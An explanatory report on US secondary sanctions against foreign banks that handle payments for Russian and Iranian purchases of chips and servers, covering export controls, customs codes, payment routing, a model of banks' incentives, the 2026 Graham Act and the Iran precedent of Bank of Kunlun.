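# Secondary sanctions on third-country banks and access to advanced computing hardware

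## What are secondary sanctions, and which computing hardware is at stake?

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a government places on foreign persons for dealing with a party it has sanctioned, even when the deal has no link to that government's territory, citizens or currency. The United States usually threatens foreign companies and banks with loss of access to the US financial system. It long used this threat mainly over Iran, but in December 2023 it issued Executive Order 14114, which extended the threat to banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry, partly to slow Russia's purchases of electronics. Most of the pressure falls on third-country banks, which are based in neither the sanctioning nor the sanctioned country. US rules call them foreign financial institutions. The goods bought with these payments range from microcontrollers for drones to racks of processors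 for artificial intelligence (AI).

### Restricting the payment, restricting the good

Primary sanctions bind the sanctioning country's own side of a transaction. American primary sanctions apply to every entity organised in the United States, every citizen and permanent resident wherever they live, and anyone physically in the country (Norton Rose Fulbright, 2022). The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs these sanctions, and the Justice Department prosecutes wilful breaches. In June 2026, for example, federal authorities arrested Jamshid Ghomi, a dual US-Iranian citizen who heads an Iranian technology company, and charged him with conspiring to supply American networking, security and encryption equipment to customers in Iran. The maximum sentence is 20 years (Chambers, *Sanctions 2026*, 2026).

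Foreigners can violate primary sanctions too, so a case against a foreign defendant is not necessarily a secondary sanctions case. According to Chambers, US rules apply to foreigners when a transaction involves a US person, US-origin goods or technology, or activity inside the United States, and a payment in dollars can count as such activity. For example, Adani Enterprises, an Indian company, agreed in May 2026 to a $275 million settlement over 32 apparent violations of US sanctions on Iran.

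Secondary sanctions can apply to transactions with no US link. Suppose a bank in China moves yuan from a Russian arms manufacturer to a Chinese parts dealer. The payment involves no Americans or dollars and may not break any US prohibition, but OFAC can still punish the bank. OFAC's *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026) describes secondary sanctions as measures explicitly aimed at non-US persons. Its examples of penalties include cutting off a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, which the bank holds at US banks to make dollar payments. The punishment is a loss of access, whereas violating primary sanctions leads to a fine or prison.

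India offers an example from the electronics trade. In a July 2024 letter to the Indian Banks' Association, US Deputy Treasury Secretary Wally Adeyemo reportedly made a thinly veiled threat against institutions that financed sensitive shipments to Russia. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026), in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a Kyiv School of Economics study, report that the shipments had dropped steeply by September, though they attribute part of the drop to Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade.

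In practice, the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. OFAC notes that most American programmes have always allowed it to sanction foreigners for "material support" to a sanctioned party, even when the programme does not mention secondary sanctions. A third-country bank with Russian customers therefore ran some risk before the December 2023 order, which made that risk explicit and specific to banks.

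Export controls restrict the goods in a sale, while bank sanctions restrict the payment. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, restricts the transfer of specified goods and technology to particular destinations, users or uses, and a seller of a controlled item needs a licence. BIS can add a distributor to the Entity List, which limits what others may ship to it, and OFAC can add the same distributor to the Specially Designated Nationals List, which freezes its US assets and bars Americans from dealing with it. The State Department also manages arms sales and keeps its own sanctions lists, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

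Many of the relevant chips come from factories outside the United States, and a control that covered only American exports would miss them. BIS narrows that gap with the foreign direct product rule, which brings certain goods made abroad with American technology under US licensing. A BIS table, BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024), sets out the test in stages:

1. **Origin.** The item must be the immediate product of listed American technology or software, or must come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Testing equipment counts.
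2. **Type.** The item must belong to a category that the particular version of the rule names.
3. **Destination or user.** The item must be bound for a restricted place or party, and the exporter must have "knowledge" of this.

A foundry in Asia needs a US licence to send a restricted buyer a controlled chip made on machinery derived from listed American technology. This applies even if the designer, owner and carrier are all non-American.

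The foreign direct product rule has several versions. The first version for Russia required licences for foreign-made items outside the low-technology category known as EAR99, according to BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions Foreign Direct Product (FDP) and De Minimus Rules* (2022). By August 2024 the Russian version also covered goods on two supplementary lists. Another version applies to Iran. The advanced computing version covers AI chips and computers that contain them. In some cases it applies worldwide if the recipient's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A separate version covers parts for supercomputers in China.

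Both the direct product rule and the threat of sanctions on banks reach companies outside the United States. The rule depends on how a chip was made, so it doesn't cover a part made without any listed American technology or equipment. The sanctions threat depends on the customer, so a bank that handles a significant payment for a Russian missile manufacturer is exposed wherever the parts come from. This matters because Hilgenstock's *Why Europe Must Develop Extraterritorial Sanctions* attributes 59.7% of Russia's imports of war-critical goods in 2023 to substitutes from Chinese producers, some of which may involve no American technology that BIS can regulate. However, a buyer who can pay without using an exposed bank avoids the sanctions threat, while the export control on the goods still applies.

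### The hardware and its customs codes

Enforcement against Russia centres on the Common High Priority (CHP) items, fifty customs codes that the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan selected as most important to Russian weapons production. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024) sorts them into four tiers and splits the third and fourth into A and B.

| Tier | Codes | Contents | Computing hardware included |
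|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits critical to precision-guided weapons, with few makers worldwide and no adequate Russian source | Processors and controllers (8542.31), memory (8542.32) |
| 2 | 5 | Other electronics that Russia may partly make but prefers to buy from the United States and its partners | Switching and routing equipment (8517.62) |
| 3.A | 16 | Further electronic components, with a broader range of suppliers | Computer processing units, including servers (8471.50) |
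| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical and other parts, such as bearings and navigation instruments | None |
| 4.A | 11 | Mostly equipment for making and testing electronics | Certain other computer units (8471.80) |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | None |

Three groups of computing hardware need separate treatment. The first is ordinary integrated circuits used in weapons, which also have extensive commercial uses. They have been found in the wreckage of Russian missiles and drones, and most are in tiers 1 and 2, where BIS applies its most comprehensive controls. The second is general-purpose servers and processors, which businesses and governments use for everyday computing. The third is AI processors, built for training or running large AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. BIS controls the most capable of these under a separate classification number,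 3A090.

Trade statistics seldom separate these groups. Customs authorities share the first six digits of a product code, and 8542.31 covers "processors and controllers". In the American tariff schedule for 2026, published in USITC's *Electrical Machinery and Equipment and Parts Thereof*, that code includes 8-bit, 16-bit and 32-bit microcontrollers, digital signal processors, graphics processing units (GPUs), central processing units (CPUs), programmable chips and systems on a chip. The schedule adds further digits that separate a GPU from an 8-bit controller, but those digits are specific to the United States. Risinger and colleagues, who reconstruct Russia's imports from its trading partners' export records, use six-digit codes. Even the American line for GPUs covers both gaming chips and AI processors.

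The legal threshold for control can also be low. An EU correlation table published by the Czech Customs Administration (2025) matches a code within 8542.31 to a control on microprocessors and microcontrollers. A clock frequency above 25 megahertz, which desktop computers had reached by about 1990, is enough to bring a chip under that control. A controlled chip may therefore be decades behind any that could train a language model.

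AI processors may never appear under 8542.31, because they often cross borders mounted on boards or built into servers. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Court of International Trade classified an Nvidia cryptocurrency-mining board as a computer part under code 8473.30, because it could not work until connected to a machine with a CPU. The board carried a GA-100 graphics processor, from the same chip family as Nvidia's A100 AI processor. U.S. Customs and Border Protection had used the same code for an accelerator from the AI hardware company SambaNova in *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022). Code 8473.30 is not among the fifty CHP codes. If other countries classify such boards in the same way, a delivery of AI accelerators to Russia would not appear in the CHP figures.

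Complete AI servers fall under a CHP code, but so do much simpler machines. In its ruling *The classification, country of origin, and eligibility under the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement* (2026), U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 under 8471.50.0150. The GB300 NVL72 is a rack of 18 trays, each with two CPUs and four GPUs, for a total of 72 GPUs. Three days later, the agency used the same ten-digit code for an importer's data processing server in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). In July, it used the code for a single board with a combined CPU and GPU and 32 gigabytes of memory in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026).

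Customs codes alone do not identify AI chips. The 25% US tariff of January 2026, which targets these chips, lists codes including 8471.50, 8471.80 and 8473.30, but EY (2026) explains that it applies only to products whose chips meet set technical parameters. According to JD Supra's *Presidential Action on Semiconductors and Critical Minerals Under Section 232*, one qualifying band covers chips with a "total processing performance" from 14,000 to 17,500 that also meet a condition on memory bandwidth. Ordinary trade statistics don't record memory bandwidth or total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. BIS acknowledges that the codes on the CHP list also cover a mixture of goods, from EAR99 items to items as sensitive as 3A090 chips. A fall in Russia's CHP imports therefore reflects trade in a broad class of electronics and is very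 weak evidence about AI processors.

### Three buyers under different pressure

Russia faces both export controls and bank sanctions. The controls cover the whole CHP list and much else, and the direct product rule extends them abroad. OFAC can sanction a foreign bank that conducts or facilitates a significant transaction for anyone connected to Russia's military-industrial base.

Iran has faced the same combination for longer. Under the Iranian Financial Sanctions Regulations (reproduced on the website CustomsMobile), the Treasury can impose strict conditions on a foreign bank's US correspondent accounts or forbid American banks to keep them open. The future of these sanctions became uncertain on 17 June 2026, when the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that committed the United States to ending sanctions on Iran and allowed 60 days for talks on a final nuclear deal. Five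 days later, OFAC issued a temporary licence that covered oil and petrochemicals but not electronics.

For China, by contrast, the main American restriction on access to computing hardware is the export control on AI chips. BIS loosened that control in January 2026 by moving certain sales from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. When a Chinese AI company cannot buy an Nvidia processor, the obstacle is usually the lack of a licensed seller, not its bank. Chinese banks do face the threat of secondary sanctions, but chiefly as third-country banks that handle other buyers' payments. China is the main channel for a different kind of chip, supplying about three quarters of the CHP goods that countries report exporting to Russia, by the count of Risinger and colleagues.

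These differences limit what a finding about one case can prove about the next. If Russian purchases of microcontrollers fell after December 2023, that may show how nervous banks affect a large, repetitive trade in cheap parts. An arms industry needs such parts in quantity, and each payment gives a bank another chance to refuse. AI processors are worth far more per shipment, so a buyer might need only a few successful deals. Risinger and colleagues draw a similar contrast between the dummy servers that smugglers have used to disguise American GPUs bound for China and the more ordinary network of distributors that supplies Russia at scale. A Russian factory that loses one source of transistors can try many others, whereas few companies make leading AI processors. A shortage of Nvidia chips in China is evidence about licences and smuggling, and it cannot show whether a threat to banks would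 have produced the same shortage.

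## How does a threat to a foreign bank stop a shipment of chips?

A distributor that demands payment in advance will not release its chips until the money arrives, so a bank that refuses to process the payment also stops the shipment. If the distributor sells on credit, the first order ships, but the unpaid invoice stops the next one. Either way, the United States can stop shipments without having to reach the seller, the carrier or the chips, provided the bank expects handling the money to cost more than it earns.

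### One payment, in dollars and in yuan

Suppose a Russian importer owes a Hong Kong distributor the equivalent of $400,000 for microcontrollers. (The companies and the sum are invented.) The importer's bank in Moscow may have dollars on its balance sheet, but apart from banknotes they are a balance at some other bank, usually in New York. That balance sits in a correspondent account. In dollars, the payment takes four steps:

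1. The importer gives its bank the distributor's name, account number and bank, usually with the contract and the invoice. The Moscow bank debits the importer.
2. The Moscow bank sends an instruction to its correspondent in New York. The usual channel is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries standardised messages between banks. SWIFT moves no money.
3. The New York bank checks the names against OFAC's lists and debits the Moscow bank's account. If the distributor's bank also has an account there, a single entry in the New York bank's books completes the transfer. If not, the money goes to another US bank through CHIPS, a clearing system that large banks own, or Fedwire, which the Federal Reserve runs.
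4. The distributor's bank in Hong Kong sees the new balance in its New York account and credits the distributor.

Settlement happens in step 3, inside the United States, even though both companies are in other countries. The New York bank must obey primary sanctions, so it would have to stop a prohibited payment. A Moscow bank without a New York account can go through a bank in, say, Dubai, but the payment still passes through a US bank. Two customers of the same Hong Kong bank can pay each other in dollars on its books, though the bank still holds most of its own dollar reserves at US banks.

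By December 2023, the United States had blocked more than 50 of Russia's largest banks, closing much of the direct route for dollar payments, according to *Executive Order Creates New Secondary Sanctions Risks for Non-U.S. Financial Institutions* (2024), an analysis by the law firm Debevoise. The firm concludes that the executive order issued that month was clearly aimed at banks outside Russia.

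The same debt can be settled in yuan without any American bank:

1. The importer buys yuan from its Moscow bank, which keeps a yuan balance in a correspondent account at a bank in mainland China.
2. The Moscow bank sends its instruction to the Chinese bank. It can use SWIFT if SWIFT still serves it, but since March 2022 the European Union has barred SWIFT from serving a growing list of Russian banks. Russia's central bank runs an alternative network, SPFS, which works only if the Chinese bank has joined it.
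3. The Chinese bank debits the Moscow bank's account and sends the yuan on to the distributor's bank. It can do this through CIPS, a Shanghai-based system that settles cross-border yuan payments under the supervision of China's central bank, or through the bank that clears yuan in Hong Kong.
4. The distributor's bank credits the distributor.

This payment settles on the books of Chinese banks, so no American bank is in a position to stop it.

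The Chinese bank is still exposed because it uses accounts in New York to serve other customers, including some who import soybeans or oil priced in dollars and some who borrow in dollars. The bank itself may also hold US government bonds. OFAC can restrict the New York accounts as punishment for the yuan payment, even though the payment did not pass through them. Debevoise states that the order covers transactions in currencies other than the dollar. OFAC (2024) illustrates this in its guidance for foreign banks, where the first example of a high-risk institution is a small bank that keeps relationships with sanctioned Russian banks to settle trade in local currency.

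The payment's currency affects which bank has to stop it. An American bank is legally required to stop a dollar payment, but if the payment is in yuan, the decision falls to the Chinese bank or the distributor's bank in Hong Kong. The United States can influence that decision only through what those banks stand to lose.

### What Executive Order 14114 covers

President Biden signed the order on 22 December 2023, adding section 11 to Executive Order 14024, the 2021 order that is the basis for most of the recent US sanctions against Russia. The law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base*, quotes the two grounds on which the Treasury can act against a foreign financial institution.

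One ground for sanctioning a foreign financial institution is that it has conducted or facilitated a significant transaction for someone the United States has already sanctioned for operating in Russia's technology, defence, construction, aerospace or manufacturing sector. The Treasury can add further sectors.

The other, broader ground concerns the activity. It applies to an institution that has handled a significant transaction, or provided any service, involving Russia's military-industrial base. This includes the direct or indirect supply to Russia of items that the Treasury has specified. No party to the transaction needs to be on a sanctions list. If a Hong Kong distributor sells specified items to a Russian trading company, the bank that handles the payment risks sanctions even if both companies have clean records.

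The term "foreign financial institution" covers far more than banks. Debevoise's summary of the definition lists money services businesses, currency dealers, securities brokers, insurers, credit card operators and dealers in precious metals. The order therefore still applies when an importer moves the payment from a bank to a currency dealer, and it also applies to an insurer who covers the cargo.

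OFAC has set no dollar amount at which a transaction becomes significant. It considers:

- the size, number and frequency of the transactions, and their nature;
- how much the institution's managers knew, and whether the transactions form a pattern;
- the connection to sanctioned persons or to Russia's military-industrial base;
- any deceptive practices;
- the effect on US national security objectives, and anything else that OFAC considers relevant.

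A single $400,000 payment for microcontrollers might not be significant in size or frequency, but its connection to a missile factory could weigh heavily if the buyer supplies one. A bank cannot know in advance whether such a payment will be judged significant. Debevoise also notes that the order requires a transaction to be significant but sets no such condition for a "service", so in principle even keeping an account open for the wrong customer could be enough to trigger sanctions.

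Section 11 also does not require the Treasury to show that the bank acted knowingly. Most comparable American powers include the word "knowingly", and OFAC's guidance on Iran, updated in October 2026, still describes a finding that a foreign bank knowingly engaged in the sanctioned activity. Morrison Foerster expects OFAC to consider a bank's knowledge when it chooses targets and penalties, and managers' awareness is one factor in deciding whether a transaction is significant. A bank that did not know may therefore be treated more leniently, but it has no right to leniency.

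The Treasury can choose between two penalties. The lighter one restricts the institution's correspondent accounts in the United States, either by forbidding US banks to open or keep them or by imposing strict conditions on them. Under a complete ban, Debevoise explains, the institution can no longer send, receive or pass on dollar transfers. A standing licence allows ten days to wind down after such a ban. The harsher penalty, full blocking, requires Americans to stop dealing with the institution and freeze any of its property they hold, which affects its securities, software contracts and card services as well as its dollar payments. No standing licence allows time to wind down after blocking, though OFAC can issue a wind-down licence with the decision.

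As Debevoise notes, the order places no compliance duties on foreign banks. Under this order, they remain free to process the payment and accept the consequences.

On 12 June 2024 OFAC changed its published guidance, widening the definition of "Russia's military-industrial base" to include everyone blocked for any reason under Executive Order 14024. This raised the number of Russian entities covered from about 1,200 to more than 4,500, according to *US fires secondary sanctions warning to trade banks* in the trade-finance magazine GTR. The additions included Sberbank and VTB, two of the country's largest banks. The Treasury said it made the change because Russia had turned its whole economy towards the war.

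The inclusion of the large Russian banks matters most for payments. Before June 2024, a Chinese bank asked to process a transfer from Sberbank could look mainly at the importer and the goods. Afterwards, any transfer from Sberbank carried a risk, even if the importer was buying shoes. GTR reports that the US action also named foreign branches of VTB and Sberbank, including those in China and Hong Kong, which made it riskier for local banks to receive yuan from a Russian bank's own branch in China.

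The change made one part of a bank's work easier. Under the original definition, a bank had to find out which sanctioned Russians OFAC had listed for operating in the five sectors, and OFAC published instructions for doing so. Since June 2024, a match with anyone blocked under Executive Order 14024 has been enough to show a risk. Banks still have the harder task of finding unlisted customers who supply the arms industry.

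Under OFAC's June guidance, the threat did not cover payments solely for permitted business, such as food, agriculture, medicine, energy and telecommunications. These examples do not include shoes or laptops. More generally, a foreign bank does not risk sanctions for a transaction that OFAC's licences under the Russia programme would allow an American to carry out.

### What the bank can see

A bank that wants to refuse only the dangerous payments must first recognise them. An ordinary transfer message contains the names and accounts of the payer and payee, the banks involved, the amount and perhaps a short reference such as an invoice number. It has no required field for a customs code. The distributor's bank in Hong Kong may see only that a trading company has paid the distributor for "electronic components".

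Banks receive more information when they finance the trade. Under a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay the seller once the seller presents specified documents, typically an invoice, a packing list and a transport document. These may describe the goods and give a declared code. But the bank doesn't open the boxes. Under the standard international rules for letters of credit, banks deal with documents and not with goods.

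Even an accurate customs code may reveal little, since simple microcontrollers and graphics processors can share one. A false description is even harder to detect. No document in the file can prove where the chips go after the named buyer receives them. An importer in Kyrgyzstan may sell to local repair shops or to a Russian drone factory, and its invoice from Hong Kong would look the same in both cases.

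OFAC recognises part of this problem in its guidance. It distinguishes the CHP list, which uses customs codes and is meant for exporters and customs officials, from a list of specified items meant for financial institutions. If a bank can't tell whether a product matches an item on its list, OFAC advises it to investigate the customer or transaction further. OFAC also suggests questionnaires for customers who export such items, signed statements from high-risk customers that they do not supply Russia's military-industrial base, and searches of trade and customs data.

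Much of this advice relies on the customer's history in place of knowledge of the goods. OFAC's example of a higher-risk customer is a microelectronics exporter founded in March 2022, the month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that is based in a high-risk country and receives repeated transfers from possible shell companies. Its lower-risk example is a household goods company in a G7 country that has banked at the same institution for 20 years and never traded with Russia. Most real customers fall somewhere between the two, such as a ten-year-old Hong Kong distributor with hundreds of buyers, a few of them in Central Asia.

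Banks can also review past transactions. In another of OFAC's examples, a bank checks every customer who exchanged money with Russian parties before the United States blocked those parties. It passes over customers who sent small sums to relatives and focuses on those who received large transfers that look like payment for goods. It may close their accounts, and then it examines the people and companies associated with them. This can expose a procurement network, but only after the first shipments have left.

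These checks cost money, need trained staff and still miss things. Debevoise warns that screening names against the sanctions list may miss transactions covered by the order's broader ground, since the parties may not be on any list. The order has no knowledge requirement, yet banks often cannot know the facts that determine whether a payment exposes them to sanctions.

### The bank's calculation

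Jason Prince, a former chief counsel of OFAC, described the choice to GTR as one between access to the US financial system and business with sanctioned Russian entities. "Take your pick," he said. A simple model shows why different banks choose differently. Let G be what a bank would earn from the Russian business, L what it would lose if OFAC sanctioned it, and p the added probability that the business leads to sanctions. A bank that cares only about expected profit refuses when

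p × L > G, or equivalently p > G / L.

The break-even probability of sanctions is G / L, where G is what the bank would gain from handling the payments and L is what it would lose if sanctioned. In an invented example, a large international bank would earn $2 million from Russian electronics payments and lose $1.5 billion if it lost access to dollars. Its break-even probability is 2 / 1,500, or about 0.13%, so it should refuse the payments if it thinks the chance of sanctions is higher than about one in 750.

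Now suppose a local bank could earn the same $2 million but does little dollar business and would lose only $1 million if sanctioned. Its ratio is 2, and no probability can exceed 1, so the threat never deters it. Even if the bank were certain that OFAC would sanction it, it would come out $1 million ahead.

A bank's size matters here only because larger banks usually do more dollar business. A large bank with few dollar customers would behave like a small local one. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, made a similar point in June 2024, saying that China's largest financial institutions had "a very strong motive not to be designated", according to GTR.

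So far the model explains why a large bank refuses dangerous payments. It can also explain why the bank refuses harmless ones, which is called over-compliance, once it includes the fact that checking payments costs money and misses some bad ones. Suppose $1.8 million of the $2 million comes from lawful payments and $0.2 million from payments that could bring sanctions. The bank can refuse everything, accept everything, or check each payment and accept only those that look lawful. Checking costs $1 million and reduces the probability of sanctions from 1% to 0.1%.

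| Policy | Expected result, large bank (loss of $1.5 billion if sanctioned) | Expected result, local bank (loss of $1 million if sanctioned) |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all Russian payments | $0 | $0 |
| Check, and accept what looks lawful | −$0.7 million | +$0.8 million |
| Accept everything without checks | −$13 million | +$1.99 million |

For the large bank, the middle row is $1.8 million minus $1 million for the checks and $1.5 million (0.1% of $1.5 billion), a loss of $0.7 million. Checking is far better than accepting everything, but refusing everything is better still. The bank therefore turns away $1.8 million of lawful business because it cannot separate that business from the rest cheaply and reliably enough. The local bank does best by accepting everything, so it would waste any money it spent on checks.

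In this model, over-compliance depends on how good the checks are. The large bank would keep its lawful Russian customers if checking reduced the probability of sanctions below about 0.053%, or one in 1,900. Cheaper checks would also help, as would a firm promise from OFAC not to punish banks that had followed its advice. OFAC makes no such promise in its guidance. It describes possible controls and says there is no "one-size-fits-all" approach.

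When large banks refuse business, banks that check less can take it. OFAC anticipates this in its guidance, which lists small and medium-sized institutions in countries with substantial Russian trade as a particularly high risk. One of its examples is a medium-sized bank that opens an office in Russia and advertises in Russian-language media to win customers whom other banks have dropped. If the large banks' retreat lets such a bank charge higher fees, G rises and the threat becomes weaker for the banks it already deterred least.

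An importer needs only one willing bank, so the threat stops a shipment altogether only if almost every bank within the importer's reach refuses. If 95 banks out of 100 refuse, there may be far fewer lawful Russian payments, but an arms manufacturer with a strong reason to look could still find and use the other five. It would pay more and wait longer, and it might have to split its orders if those five banks could process only so much.

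The local bank could lose more than $1 million if OFAC fully blocks it. A restriction on US correspondent accounts means little to a bank that has none. But under the June 2024 definition, a bank blocked under Executive Order 14024 becomes part of "Russia's military-industrial base" for the purposes of secondary sanctions. Any other foreign bank that handles a significant transaction for it is then at risk, including the large Chinese bank through which the local bank may settle its yuan payments. If the Chinese bank cut it off and its loss rose to $50 million, the break-even probability would be 4%, whereas at a loss of $1 million even certain punishment would not deter the local bank.

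Correspondents can also apply pressure before OFAC acts. Another of the guidance's high-risk examples is a small bank that sends frequent payments through its correspondent for customers whom OFAC later blocks, and cannot explain the payments when the correspondent asks. The correspondent has its own L to protect. A local bank that depends on a large bank is therefore partly subject to that bank's caution, unlike one that deals only with similar local banks.

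The value of p is the hardest to estimate because banks have to infer it from what the Treasury does, and as of June 2024 the Treasury had not yet used the new power against any foreign bank. Laura Deegan, a sanctions lawyer at Miller & Chevalier, told GTR that the true test would be whether OFAC began to use it. But some Turkish banks had halted Russian payments within weeks of the order. This is consistent with a break-even probability of a fraction of 1%, because a bank facing a large enough loss has reason to stop payments before any other bank is punished.

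Washington has since sent different signals about Russia and Iran. Chambers' *US Economic Sanctions*, an August 2026 survey, describes a marked slowdown in new sanctions listings over Russia. In September 2026, the Treasury acted against a bank in Türkiye that it accused of giving the Iranian government access to international banking (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime’s Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*). A bank with both Russian and Iranian customers could reasonably assign very different probabilities to being sanctioned over each group. For a large bank, the Russian probability might still be high enough to deter it. A drop from 1% to 0.2% would leave it above the 0.13% break-even point, but a drop to 0.1% would not.

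A very large bank may also doubt that the United States would ever punish it, because cutting it off would hurt American companies and markets too. The model's prediction for the largest banks is therefore ambiguous, since they would lose the most from sanctions but may be the least likely to face them.

### The 2026 sanctions law

Executive Order 14114 allows but does not require the Treasury to sanction a bank. In 2026 Congress tried to make some of these penalties mandatory through the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act.

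The bill's introduced text, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026), approached foreign banks from three directions:

- Section 103 required the president to sanction any foreign financial institution that engaged in significant transactions with Sberbank, VTB, Gazprombank or any other bank wholly or partly owned by the Russian state. The penalties were cumulative: full blocking, a ban or strict conditions on US correspondent accounts, and at least two further sanctions from a 2017 law. The president could spare a bank if the Treasury Secretary found that sanctions would not serve US economic or foreign policy interests.
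- Section 102 required sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly sold goods for Russia's defence industry, or facilitated such sales. It expressly included everything on the CHP list. A bank counts as a foreign person, so one that knowingly financed a sale of listed chips could fall under this section. "Knowingly" included cases where the person should have known.
- Section 110 concerned messaging. It targeted financial messaging services that the Treasury found were knowingly being used to get round the sanctions, but allowed the president to exempt a service that was important to American banks, as SWIFT is.

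Section 103 had a stricter penalty than the executive order but a narrower trigger, which depended on the Russian bank involved. A payment for missile parts from a privately owned Russian bank would not have met section 103's test, though it could still have met the order's. The bill would also have kept sanctions under existing executive orders on Russia in effect.

The White House backed the bill on 28 July (Office of Management and Budget, *Statement of Administration Policy*, 2026). The Senate passed it on 7 August. The House followed on 16 September by 262 votes to 159 (ABC News, *House passes Russia and Iran sanctions bill championed by Sen. Lindsey Graham*, 2026), and President Trump signed it two days later. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *President signs Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act of 2026* (2026), the enacted version kept both the sanctions on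 foreign banks that deal with specified Russian banks and the Treasury Secretary's exception. The law firm also says the president has broad power to waive the Act's sanctions, restrictions and duties if he certifies to Congress that this is in the national interest.

Objections in the House centred on that waiver. CBS News quoted two Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Don Beyer, who complained that the president already had the power to impose these sanctions and had refused to use it. Hughes Hubbard's *Jeremy Paner Analyzes the Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act* summarises the view of Paner, a sanctions lawyer, who also thought the new powers duplicated existing law, though he thought they indicated which targets would take priority. In the bank's calculation, the law added little to L, since the Treasury could already block a foreign bank. It would have raised p by removing some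 of the Treasury's discretion, but the waiver gave that discretion back.

The president signed the waiver on 16 October, two days before the Graham Act's sanctions were due to take effect, according to ABC News' *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* (2026). Raufoglu reports in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* that it covered nearly all of the law's substantive sanctions, tariffs and restrictions. The Act is law, but its mandatory penalties for foreign banks have therefore most likely never applied. The waiver does not remove the Treasury's separate power under Executive Order 14114, which remains the main American threat to a bank that transfers a Russian importer's yuan to Hong Kong.

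## What did bank sanctions over Iran achieve?

From 2010 onwards, most of the world's large banks gave up business with Iran rather than risk their US accounts, although the Treasury closed the accounts of only two foreign banks under the main law. The threat also helped cut Iran's oil exports on two occasions. But trade moved to banks with little to lose in the United States and to front companies that hid the Iranian customer, and in 2024 billions of dollars of this trade still passed through American banks.

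### Banks first, then oil

Congress targeted foreign banks in the Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act (CISADA), which President Obama signed on 1 July 2010. Three weeks earlier, a UN Security Council resolution had called on states to end correspondent relationships with Iranian banks if they had reasonable grounds to believe the money could contribute to Iran's nuclear programme. Governments were free to interpret that call loosely, but CISADA added a penalty. The August 2010 rule implementing it, published on govinfo, describes "new mandatory sanctions on foreign financial institutions" that helped Iranian proliferation or terrorism. The penalties covered correspondent accounts and payable-through accounts, which let a foreign bank's customers make payments directly through a US bank. According to US Treasury's *CISADA*, the rule also barred companies owned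 by US banks from knowingly dealing with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the military force that controls much of Iran's economy.

Treasury officials spent the first year explaining the law abroad. David Cohen, who ran the Treasury's sanctions work, told a Senate committee in 2011 that officials had met banks, regulators and governments in nearly 50 countries. According to the Iran Times, Cohen's message was that a bank could do business with the United States or with the listed Iranian banks, but not both, and that bankers seldom found the choice hard.

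Oil was largely exempt at this stage because buyers could still pay Iran's central bank. Iran exported roughly 2.5 million barrels of crude a day in 2011, about as much as before, but paying for it had become harder. After India's central bank closed the usual clearing route in December 2010, Indian refiners ran up debts to Iran for months. Iran kept shipping oil because it was willing to wait for payment.

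Under a US defence law signed on 31 December 2011, foreign banks risked US sanctions if they handled significant transactions with Iran's central bank, including payments for oil. In March 2012 the European Union ordered SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian banks on the EU sanctions list, so those banks had to arrange payments by slower and less reliable means. An EU embargo on Iranian crude took full effect on 1 July and also barred European insurers from covering the cargoes.

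The American law made an exception for banks from countries that the Secretary of State found had "significantly reduced" their purchases of Iranian crude, according to the law firm White & Case. A Korean bank could therefore keep paying for Iranian oil as long as Korea bought less of it. The White House said that by the end of July every major buyer had cut its purchases and received an exception, and it presented this as proof that the policy worked. The threat to banks had indeed become a way to enforce cuts in oil purchases, but the exceptions also kept the remaining trade lawful under US rules. Exports settled at a little over 1 million barrels a day in 2013.

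From February 2013, a further American rule restricted how Iran could use the money from those remaining sales. A buyer's bank kept its exception only if it held Iran's earnings in the buyer's own country, where Iran could spend them on local goods or on food and medicine. Iran could not, for example, use yuan earned in China to buy German machine tools.

### Bank of Kunlun

On 31 July 2012 the Treasury used CISADA against Bank of Kunlun in China and Elaf Islamic Bank in Iraq. US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Kunlun Bank in China and Elaf Bank in Iraq* (2012) accused both of knowingly handling significant transactions for Iranian banks already under US sanctions. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Obama Administration Announces New US Sanctions Targeting Iran*, the evidence against Kunlun included dealings with Bank Tejarat and at least one letter-of-credit payment for an affiliate of the Revolutionary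 Guards.

The Treasury chose the lighter kind of penalty. US banks had ten days to close any accounts they held for the two banks, but they did not have to freeze the banks' assets or reject every transaction involving them, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Expands US Extraterritorial Sanctions on Iran's Petroleum Sales*. The Treasury removed Elaf from the list in May 2013, less than ten months after penalizing it. Kunlun's penalty was still in force in December 2020, and by then OFAC had punished no other banks in this way, according to a sanctions.org page, *OFAC iran FAQ 207*.

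Kunlun could keep doing Iranian business because China National Petroleum Corporation, a state oil company, was a major shareholder, and the bank's Chinese customers had Iranian oil to pay for. Kunlun had a large gain from this business (G) and, once it had lost its US accounts, much less left to lose (L). It became the main Chinese channel for trade with Iran, so China's large banks could leave Iranian payments to Kunlun and avoid risking their own dollar accounts.

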